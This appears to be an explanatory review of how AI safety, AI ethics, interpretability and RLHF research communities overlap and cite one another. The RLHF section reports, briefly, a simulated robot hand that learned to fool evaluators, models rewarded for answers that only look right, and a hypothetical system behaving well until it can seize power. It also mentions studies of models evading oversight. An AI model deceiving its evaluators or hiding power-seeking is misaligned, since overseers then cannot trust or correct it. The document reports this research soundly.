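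Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed to the recent part of this trend by making scientific prose more uniform. A change of subject could also have contributed. As safety researchers turned from game-playing agents to chatbots, they would have started writing about users, text and harmful content, as ethics researchers already did, even if they never read ethics papers. Comparing both fields with an unrelated one would help distinguish these explanations. If cryptography papers had also drifted towards the ethics average, the cause would probably be writing style.

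The researchers also sorted the papers by hand, using separate lists of risks and remedies for the two fields. One of them read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories. In a second pass, papers could receive categories from the other field's lists, which revealed the overlaps. These depend on one person's judgment, but they are specific enough for others to check. Several correspond loosely to the four alignment groups:

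| Alignment group | Shared interest | Emphasis in ethics | Emphasis in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can use and that help hold someone accountable | Understanding a network's internals to prevent failures |
| RLHF | Learning human values | Recording the values of diverse groups | Learning preferences from feedback or demonstrations |
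| Evaluations | Better benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory | The trade-off between fairness and accuracy | Formal properties of agents |

The two fields also shared concerns about weak governance, undisclosed training data, and systems that fail when conditions change. Other subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers often involved members of the public in their studies, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Only safety researchers studied how to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

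Researchers can study the same topics without working together. In *Scholarly network similarities*, Yan and Ding compared six kinds of research network and found that topic and co-authorship networks were the least alike. People usually find co-authors among colleagues, supervisors and friends. A computer scientist and a legal scholar can both worry about misleading benchmarks and never meet, because they work in different departments and attend different conferences. They may also want different things from the same work. An explanation that lets a rejected loan applicant appeal is of little use to someone looking for signs of deception inside a neural network.

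The two studies might not conflict. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers and did not report homophily for each year, so collaboration may have been growing as the texts became more similar. They also used conference papers, whereas the safety half of the other corpus drew heavily on laboratories' own publications.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to build on the shared problems while being open about what they can't agree on. They contrast this with outright confrontation, refusal to engage, and "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the fields share a venue but talk past each other. They warn that researchers who merely coexist may rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. They did not count how often each of these happens.

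### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the fields together. IASEAI held its first conference in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, at UNESCO House in Paris in 2026.

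The IASEAI proceedings list 58 items, including *Mind the Gap!*, and cover both safety and ethics. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* examines whether models could evade oversight, while *AI Greenwashing?* examines the environmental policies of AI companies. Roytburg and Miller noted that even this association's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The conference lets researchers from the two fields meet, but it is too new to tell whether they will go on to write papers together.

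Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tracks that would require technical and social scientists to co-author papers. This rule would lower homophily, though some of the new collaborations might exist mainly to satisfy it. Their proposal for shared benchmarks seems more likely to produce a real exchange of ideas. The benchmarks would test whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly, so the designers would need to understand both problems.

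### Whether there are really two camps

Some critics reject the description of the field as split in two. In a July 2023 post quoted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender argued that talk of a "schism" implies the two sides were once a single whole, and she denied that they ever were. If she is right, the low rate of collaboration is not evidence that a united field broke apart. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, so they can't show whether the two sides were united before then.

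Bristow and colleagues call the division into AI safety and AI ethics camps a "false binary". They accept that the two fields have different values and academic roots, but argue that the usual stereotypes leave out many people, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and those who want faster AI progress. People also disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether AI companies hold too much power, and a person's view on one of these questions often doesn't predict their view on another.

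Other writers have divided the debate differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* counts three groups. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) finds a wide range of opinion within AI ethics alone, from people who think better technology will solve society's problems to people who mainly see unacceptable risks. Still, the two-camp picture remains popular. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the research community of 2023 as "highly fractured" between "often opposing camps", but accepts that their concerns overlap.

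The two large studies both sorted papers into safety and ethics before measuring anything, so they cannot show how many camps there are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assumed a binary division for convenience, and they left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to combine the two. Where the line falls also depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness", "out-of-distribution" and "explainability", so some of the gap they measured may be between ethics and general work on reliability and machine learning.

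The available data fit a spectrum better than two camps. Some researchers specialize at either end, many fall in between, and they clearly tend to write with colleagues who have similar interests. Running a clustering algorithm on the co-authorship links alone could test this. The case for two camps would be much stronger if the largest clusters matched the safety and ethics labels, but if they matched universities, companies or technical methods, the divide between safety and ethics would be just one of several.

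## The two interpretability communities

Two groups of interpretability researchers study the internal workings of the same language models, often with the same methods, but for several years they published in different places. The older group, NLP interpretability, grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. The younger group, mechanistic interpretability, grew out of research on image-recognition networks and has closer ties to AI alignment.

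Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give a detailed history of the split in *Mechanistic?*. Both were publishing on NLP interpretability by 2019 and cite their own papers among the earlier work, so they are writing as participants. They also discussed the split with mechanistic researchers, including Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the best known.

### How two groups came to study the same models

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. Interest grew after 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, became the dominant approach to standard language tasks. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for "interpretability and analysis", which gave these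 researchers an audience that many had struggled to find.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread. OpenAI researchers published the thread, a series of posts about networks that classify images, between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, researchers usually explained such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the analysis of circuits, small groups of connected components, from saliency maps. Some of the team then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021.

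They had little reason to know the NLP literature, because machine-learning researchers treated vision as the core of their subject and language as an application. At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The interpretability clusters in Toner and Acharya's citation map show the same emphasis on vision.

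Newcomers to the mechanistic interpretability community widened its gap with NLP interpretability researchers. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, some of them through the MATS fellowship. They often joined because of the argument that language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

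Conjecture's web post *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) is typical of the period. It summarises discussions among some independent researchers and researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, none of which is a university.

Many NLP researchers did not know the mechanistic interpretability community existed. Mechanistic researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

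Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) retell this history in *Unboxing the Black Box* but say that both groups shared the goal of AI safety. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for this claim, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the shared motives as curiosity, social responsibility and a wish to improve the tools. Fear of catastrophe was mainly a motive on the mechanistic side.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

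Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using the word in four ways:

| Meaning | Research it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Anything by members of the mechanistic community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

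Their example of the narrow technical meaning is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model will usually predict "B". One part of the model finds an earlier "A", and another part picks out whatever came after it. This explanation qualifies because it describes causes inside the model. Testing the model on thousands of such strings would not qualify, because it doesn't examine the model's internals. Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation has to cover the whole path from input to output. The induction head explanation would not meet that definition, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

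The same paper often fits only one of the two meanings, technical or cultural. A linguist's careful causal experiment on a language model, presented at an ACL conference, meets the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one. A forum post that only notes which texts activate a neuron may meet just the cultural definition.

Keyword counts of mechanistic interpretability papers are unreliable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They warn that such searches miss blog posts and relevant papers that don't use the term. In medical databases, the searches also pick up unrelated work, such as a study combining machine learning with mechanistic models of brain tumours.

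In their history of the two communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL community. This method suits a history of two cultures, but it would be a poor way to measure how separate they are. Labels based on people's contacts would themselves create some of the separation, much as the keyword labels did in the study of safety and ethics.

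### Rediscovered methods and missing citations

The NLP researchers' main complaint was that newcomers kept reinventing their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe go through four lines of earlier work, each of which had already attracted criticism:

| Earlier NLP work | Problem that critics raised | Later mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on word vectors, from 2013 | Some properties of the vectors had little to do with how models behaved | Steering vectors, which push a model's activity in a chosen direction |
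| Attention maps, from 2015 | The words a model attends to may not explain its answer | Descriptions of what individual attention heads do |
| Probes, from 2016 | Some seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones | Linear probes and the logit lens |
| Neurons linked to sentiment or syntax, from 2017 | A large model may not reduce to the sum of its neurons | Circuits and sparse autoencoders |

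A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, and researchers have proposed the same remedy, which is to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. The most serious harm from the split is probably that mechanistic researchers repeated arguments about correlation and causation that NLP researchers had been having for years.

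Activation patching is the clearest case of misplaced credit. A researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that makes it answer wrongly, then reruns the corrupted prompt with one internal activation copied in from the normal run. If the right answer comes back, that activation probably matters. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda attributed the technique to ROME, a paper from that year about locating and editing facts in a language model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In the guide, Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but ROME, which uses patching, as non-mechanistic.

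Most of the evidence of missing citations comes from social media posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite six NLP researchers who said in 2023 or 2024 that the other community's work lacked novelty or ignored earlier papers. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised one paper but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

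These complaints came from experts, and the activation patching example is easy to check. But Saphra and Wiegreffe selected the examples to document a dispute, and researchers in every field complain that others have failed to cite them. Nobody sampled mechanistic papers to count how many omitted an obvious precedent, or checked whether NLP papers neglected relevant forum posts at a similar rate.

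The problem seems to have gone beyond a few careless papers. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, so someone who learned the subject from them could read everything assigned without encountering the earlier work.

### What the mechanistic side thought was new

The Circuits thread had a strong claim to novelty in computer vision, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept it. Researchers in that field had relied on saliency maps, whose reliability was in growing doubt, and the thread offered a different kind of explanation.

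Mechanistic researchers working on language models made their case partly on the ambition of their goal. In 2021 the Anthropic team compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. NLP researchers had catalogued attention heads that behaved predictably, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads cooperate. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the induction heads work went beyond earlier research and excited people in NLP. They also say that mechanistic studies of attention more often included causal tests.

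*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, describes concept-based research as top-down and mechanistic research as bottom-up. Concept-based researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for signs of it in the model. Mechanistic researchers start with the model's components and try to work out what they do.

This distinction is useful for describing two research strategies, but it does not separate the two communities. Mechanistic researchers routinely use linear probes, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka even describe mechanistic methods as "top-down". Bereska and Gavves classify representation engineering, which adjusts a model's behaviour by altering how it represents a concept, as concept-based. The paper that Belinkov criticised seems to be the one that introduced representation engineering, so one of the best-known examples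 of a mechanistic paper ignoring NLP research is not mechanistic by this definition.

In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. That was probably the most accurate answer available. Mechanistic researchers later took up a form of saliency, which Olah had coined the term to exclude. The NLP critics were largely right about individual tools, but the mechanistic researchers had a better case for circuits and for the goal of explaining a model's computations piece by piece.

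### Interpretability's place within NLP

The older community was well connected to its parent discipline, NLP. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) tested the criticism that interpretability research has little effect on the rest of NLP. The study built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and the papers that these cited or that cited them.

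The topic labels for the original papers came from the conferences' own tracks, and 477 of these papers were on interpretability and analysis. A classifier labelled the rest from their titles and abstracts. In two tests on recognising interpretability papers, it was right 78% and 88% of the time.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, but this would also happen if papers cited each other at random. If the 12 topic labels were equally common, random citation would put 92% of citations outside any given topic. Mosbach and colleagues report that interpretability did not stand out from other tracks on this measure.

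Interpretability research stood out for how often people cited it. An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper from the same year. Only papers on ethics and on large language models tended to have more citations than interpretability papers that year.

Interpretability also had the second-highest median betweenness of any track. Its median paper lay on about one shortest path in eight million (1.23 × 10⁻⁷), compared with one in five million for papers on large language models. However, the network includes the references and citations of the conference papers, not those of every paper around them. A conference paper with many links is therefore likely to lie on many paths, and its high betweenness may partly reflect how often people cite it.

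Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP. Of the 61% who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. All but five respondents considered interpretability important, though people who like it were probably more willing to answer. Respondents who mostly read interpretability papers rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than other respondents did.

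The researchers also examined 456 papers on other topics that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced, and about a third proposed a new method. But the "interpretability and analysis" category is broad enough to include datasets that test models for stereotypes. People trying to reduce bias naturally cite these datasets, and such citations don't show that anyone learned something from looking inside a network.

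These findings are weak evidence about alignment research, because the study had no category for it and a researcher could be central to the network without ever having read an alignment paper. The citations from "outside" came from papers on subjects such as efficient methods, machine learning and large language models. The study built the network starting from papers at two NLP conferences and did not use BlackboxNLP papers as starting points. It also did not start from the main machine-learning conferences, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Anthropic's research posts, where the mechanistic community published almost all its work.

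Survey respondents did, however, name some mechanistic papers and blog posts as influences on their work. Mosbach and colleagues single out a metaphor from Anthropic's 2021 work on transformers, in which components read from and write to a "residual stream". NLP researchers were evidently using some mechanistic ideas by early 2024, though the citation network could not be used to measure how many.

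### How much separation is normal

Papers in neighbouring fields of AI mostly cite work from their own field, so some separation between the two communities would be unsurprising even without a cultural divide. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024, divided by venue into NLP, vision and machine learning. The machine learning papers all came from the NeurIPS conference.

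The study's main result is that between 2022 and 2024, papers in each field were linked to others in the same field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as would be expected at random. The researchers built these links from similar abstracts and from sentences stating, for example, a limitation or a direction for future work. When they repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations, the figures were slightly lower, at 2.0 to 2.3.

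These ratios are hard to compare because the fields differ in size. NLP supplied 41% of the papers, so its ratio could not exceed 2.4, while the ceiling for machine learning was about 3.5. Multiplying each ratio for real citations by the cited field's share of the papers gives the approximate share of references:

| Citing papers | References to NLP | References to machine learning | References to vision |
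|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Machine learning (NeurIPS) | 16% | 65% | 19% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 64% |

By this measure NLP was the most inward-looking of the three fields, although it had the lowest ratio. NeurIPS papers cited vision slightly more than they cited NLP, even though the corpus contained many more NLP papers. Muntakim and colleagues conclude that citations between fields fell below the random level in every direction. But in the real citations one direction exceeded that level, with vision papers citing machine learning 1.12 times as often as expected.

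This provides a rough baseline for the dispute over interpretability. A mechanistic paper at NeurIPS with one in six of its references to NLP conferences would be typical of NeurIPS, which suggests that some of the missing citations were due to field-wide habits. But many NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with language, and a paper on the internals of a language model ought to cite NLP research more often than average. Matching the average would therefore be weak evidence that it cited enough. The study has no separate figures for interpretability, and it leaves out ICML and ICLR, where many interpretability papers appear.

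### Shared workshops and author lists

The organisers of BlackboxNLP were the first to reach out. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues. The 2023 workshop included a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where the speakers discussed the divide and Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with the specialised NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that an ACL rule on preprints had discouraged some people, but the ACL has since changed it.

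In July 2024 Barez, Chan and colleagues held the first Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability at a major machine-learning conference, ICML. The organisers included Nanda and Mor Geva, a co-author of the NLP citation study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), the announcement on the Alignment Forum, welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability and listed Olah and the academic David Bau among the speakers. On the workshop's website, the organisers described "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with its own notation and terms. This divide overlaps with the one between NLP and alignment but is slightly different.

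Wiegreffe, who had just documented the split, helped to organise the next such workshop, which attracted more than 600 people, according to the NeurIPS 2025 programme. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third for ICML 2026, planned around a disagreement between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches within mechanistic interpretability. By then, researchers seem to have argued more about what the research should aim for than about who had invented it.

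BlackboxNLP also changed. It received 66 submissions in 2023, according to that year's proceedings, and 99 in 2025. In the 2025 proceedings, the organisers listed mechanistic interpretability first among the workshop's topics. One paper, co-written by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, presented a software library for finding circuits. Several shorter contributions dealt with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is also a common subject in alignment research. The workshop still included linguistic work, such as papers on prepositional phrases and Chinese classifiers.

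The 2025 workshop also ran a competition to locate circuits in language models, based on the MIB benchmark. ICML's 2025 programme lists 23 presenters for the MIB paper, including Wiegreffe, Arcuschin Moreno and two of BlackboxNLP's organisers, Aaron Mueller and Dana Arad. A shared benchmark is stronger evidence of a common field than a shared panel, because competitors have to agree on what counts as success.

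Researchers from the two communities have also written surveys together. Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote the 2025 survey led by Sharkey with Geva, Bau and Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the causal methods that mechanistic researchers later adopted. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues credit the NLP and representation-learning communities with probes and attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the output. They add that these methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis.

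*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) goes further by proposing a common framework. Belinkov and Bau are both co-authors, and the survey appeared in the NLP journal *Computational Linguistics* with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title. It draws on causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step, or mediator. In a language model, the mediator might be a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the model's internal activity. The framework sorts studies by which mediator they examine and how they search for it, regardless of the researchers' community. Even if the two communities merge socially, their research can remain disorganised. Mueller and colleagues still see little unity in interpretability, because most studies use their own evaluations and lack a shared theory.

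Mechanistic work has also reached the main ACL conference. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe had said that the mechanistic community was still neglecting it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argued there for auditing mechanistic research itself. Some NLP researchers have also moved towards alignment. John Hewitt, who co-wrote two 2019 papers on probing, spoke at the Interplay Workshop, which is about how models' behaviour relates to their internals. The title of his talk described such work as "alignment research with a big bet".

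These examples are not independent, because the same people appear in several of them. Fazl Barez helped to organise the 2024 and 2025 workshops, led the 2026 survey and co-wrote the ACL paper on auditing. Geiger is a co-author of the 2025 survey and the MIB benchmark and helped to organise both workshops. A few organisers can bring the two communities' leaders together without changing what most members do. The venues also remain partly separate. Every edition of BlackboxNLP since 2018 has accompanied an NLP conference, according to its 2026 page, while the workshops with "mechanistic" in their names have mostly met elsewhere. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues brought the label back to vision research with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at the conference CVPR.

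### Whether the two groups now cite each other more

No published study seems to have measured citations between the two communities before or after these efforts, but they have probably risen. People who organise workshops and write surveys together almost certainly know of each other's work, and reviewers at an ACL conference are likely to notice a missing citation to an ACL paper. But surveys are a poor guide to how often ordinary papers cite the other community, because surveys aim to cite all the relevant work.

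Growth in the label's use doesn't settle the question either. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times the previous figure. Some of that growth may be relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLP researchers had begun to call their work mechanistic to join the conversation, and that grants and student interest gave them further reasons. If an NLP researcher adopts the label but keeps citing the same NLP papers, a keyword study will record more mechanistic papers citing NLP research.

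A better study would classify researchers by what they had published before mid-2023, then follow their references from 2021 to 2026. It would include forum posts and leave out surveys. It would also report citations in each direction separately, because the complaints of 2023 were about mechanistic papers neglecting NLP, and NLP papers may have neglected mechanistic work just as often. A good small test would be to collect the papers that use activation patching and count, year by year, how many cite either of the 2020 studies and how many cite only the 2022 paper.

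Researchers who entered the field after about 2024 would be hard to classify. For example, a doctoral student who learned the subject from a joint survey, entered the MIB competition and presented at both BlackboxNLP and a mechanistic workshop doesn't clearly belong to either community. No one has yet measured the distinction between the two communities, and it may become impossible to measure if most newcomers are like this.

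## How human feedback research moved into mainstream machine learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of economics and robotics, became a main project of alignment teams at a few companies, and is now a routine part of building language models. Most people who use it today probably have no connection with alignment research, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### From robots to video games

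*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. In inverse reinforcement learning, machines make similar inferences from watching people. Two early papers on this method, from 2000 and 2004, were among the three most-cited works in the robotics-based clusters that Toner and Acharya found. They thought reward learning might fit the idea of AI safety less well than robustness or interpretability.

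Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, which is hard if the robot has many joints and isn't shaped like a person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge behaviour instead. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The sixth, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address.

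In their system, an agent practises a task and a contractor compares pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts the contractor's choices, and the agent trains to earn that predicted reward. The prediction uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

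The agents learned most of the study's Atari games and simulated robot tasks from at most five hours of human feedback per task. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for it.

Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was scaling up an existing approach. They credited the basic method to papers from 2012 and 2014, and also discussed inverse reinforcement learning and earlier experiments in training agents with human feedback. One sentence of their introduction mentions worries about misaligned AI, citing Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano and Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so their later paper came from people in the alignment community, but it drew most of its technical ideas from elsewhere.

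Reinforcement-learning researchers soon took it up in their own papers. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presented it as extending older preference-based methods and greatly reducing the human effort required. *B-Pref* (2021) used the same framework in a benchmark for comparing algorithms. Language models later became the main application, but Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) still gave control and robotics the fullest coverage in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because many of the fundamental techniques originated in those fields.

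### From summaries to chatbots

Language researchers had already been using reinforcement learning for several years, as Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. They rewarded translation and summarisation systems for using the same words as a human-written reference text. The systems sometimes learned to produce clumsy text that scored well, so researchers developed rewards that compared meanings instead.

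OpenAI's researchers started with the method of the 2017 paper and applied it to text. In their 2020 paper on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model on people's choices between summaries and penalised the language model for drifting too far from its original version. Without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues compared people's choices with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, but Gehrmann criticises them for not using newer measures or existing collections of human judgments.

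*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI's alignment team carried out the project, called InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. By publication, two of the 20 authors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.

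The InstructGPT paper cites much more language research than the 2017 paper does. Its review of related work begins with alignment and human feedback, including earlier experiments in dialogue and translation, but most of it covers instruction-following and the harms of language models. Ouyang and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others as an example of how abstract alignment research had been. A citation network would show this as a link from RLHF to agent foundations, even though the authors were contrasting the two approaches.

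Anthropic published two papers on AI assistants in 2022, both led by Yuntao Bai. For the first, people held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between its replies, and the researchers used these choices to train it to be helpful and harmless. They named InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA chatbot as the most similar earlier work. In the second, on "Constitutional AI", an AI system judged harmfulness in place of people, following written principles.

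Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, removed the separate reward model. RLHF for language models usually maximises the predicted reward r minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives an answer y the probability p₀(y), the ideal trained model gives it a probability p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

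r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + c

The constant c is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. Researchers can therefore adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit people's choices, without reinforcement learning. This made the method simpler and probably easier for university groups to use. Rafailov and colleagues cited both RLHF for language models and older research on learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues had in 2017 cited work on inverse reinforcement learning by Chelsea Finn, one of Rafailov's co-authors.

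### Alignment research or product development

By late 2022, alignment researchers disagreed about whether RLHF belonged to their field. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, argued that people were confusing several questions. He thought that training a very powerful system on feedback from unaided people would probably go badly, because people would sometimes reward answers that only looked right, and a system waiting for a chance to seize power could behave well until it had one. But he expected better plans to include some form of training on feedback. He compared RLHF to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which he thought would probably be part of any alignment plan but would not call an alignment technique.

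The main argument for calling RLHF research alignment research is that it makes other alignment work possible. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also learn a reward from human judgments. However, Christiano rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar case for testing alignment methods on real products, but acknowledged that this did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

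Ouyang and colleagues also distinguished their work from ordinary fine-tuning, which companies do to make a model perform well for their own purposes. They said they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. This distinction depends on the researchers' motives, and two teams with different motives could run the same training procedure. The boundary was hard to maintain even at OpenAI, where some of Christiano's team began applying the method to products after the summarisation work, an effort that became a separate team.

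The strongest objection was that RLHF had sped up the race to build dangerous AI. In the replies to Christiano's post, one critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the conversational format, easy public access and improvements in the underlying model. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF eventually. The critic replied that no laboratory without close ties to OpenAI's researchers had built a comparable system.

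Christiano and the critic were closer in their estimates than their rhetoric suggested. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once the critic explained that it was a share of $200–500 billion in total AI investment. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed that releasing it had brought AGI forward by eight to 16 weeks. Both guesses were rough and concerned ChatGPT as a whole.

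RLHF research can still be alignment research even though the method was clearly valuable for products. The 2017 paper and InstructGPT had explicit alignment aims, and later proposals built on them. A 2026 paper that uses the same method to make a chatbot more popular has a much weaker claim to being alignment research. Studies of the field should therefore classify RLHF papers by the problem they address rather than the method they use.

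### A joint critique from 14 institutions

Casper and colleagues examined RLHF's weaknesses in detail. The 32 authors came from 14 institutions, including MIT, Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. One worked at Apollo Research, and none listed a large AI company as their employer. The five advisers included Anca Dragan, Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık, who had all studied how robots learn from people. Researchers from the method's early literature were therefore now helping to criticise its use in language models.

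They listed 13 problems that better versions of RLHF could reasonably address and 10 "fundamental" ones that would require a different method or extra safeguards. They admitted that the distinction is not sharp. The table gives an example of each kind for each of the three training stages.

| Stage | Problem that better RLHF could address | Fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | Evaluators make careless mistakes | People can't reliably judge tasks that are too difficult for them |
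| Learning the reward | Testing a reward model is expensive | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Training the model | Outputs become less varied | The model may pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even if its rewards were correct |

Some of the fundamental problems with human feedback come from the comparisons evaluators make. In one example, option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The evaluator will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although B has a much higher average score. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object because evaluators, who saw only a flat image, thought it was grasping the object.

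Casper and colleagues recommended that developers combine RLHF with other safeguards, including interpretability and evaluations, rather than abandon it, and they cited research on both. They also cited a 2018 paper on how measures fail when people optimise them, co-written by Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations. Their critique therefore draws on all four groups, though a survey is more likely to do this than an ordinary research paper.

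### How success can dissolve a cluster

When a method becomes standard, people with many different aims adopt it, and the community that developed it can become hard to find in a citation network. Suppose that safety researchers write 50 papers on RLHF, with 20% of their references going to other alignment groups. Product developers then write another 950 papers, with only 1% of their references going to those groups. If all the papers have equally long reference lists, the overall share falls from 20% to about 2%. RLHF research would then appear to have separated from the rest of alignment, even if the safety researchers had not changed their citation habits. A clustering algorithm might also group the founding papers with the many newer ones that cite them.

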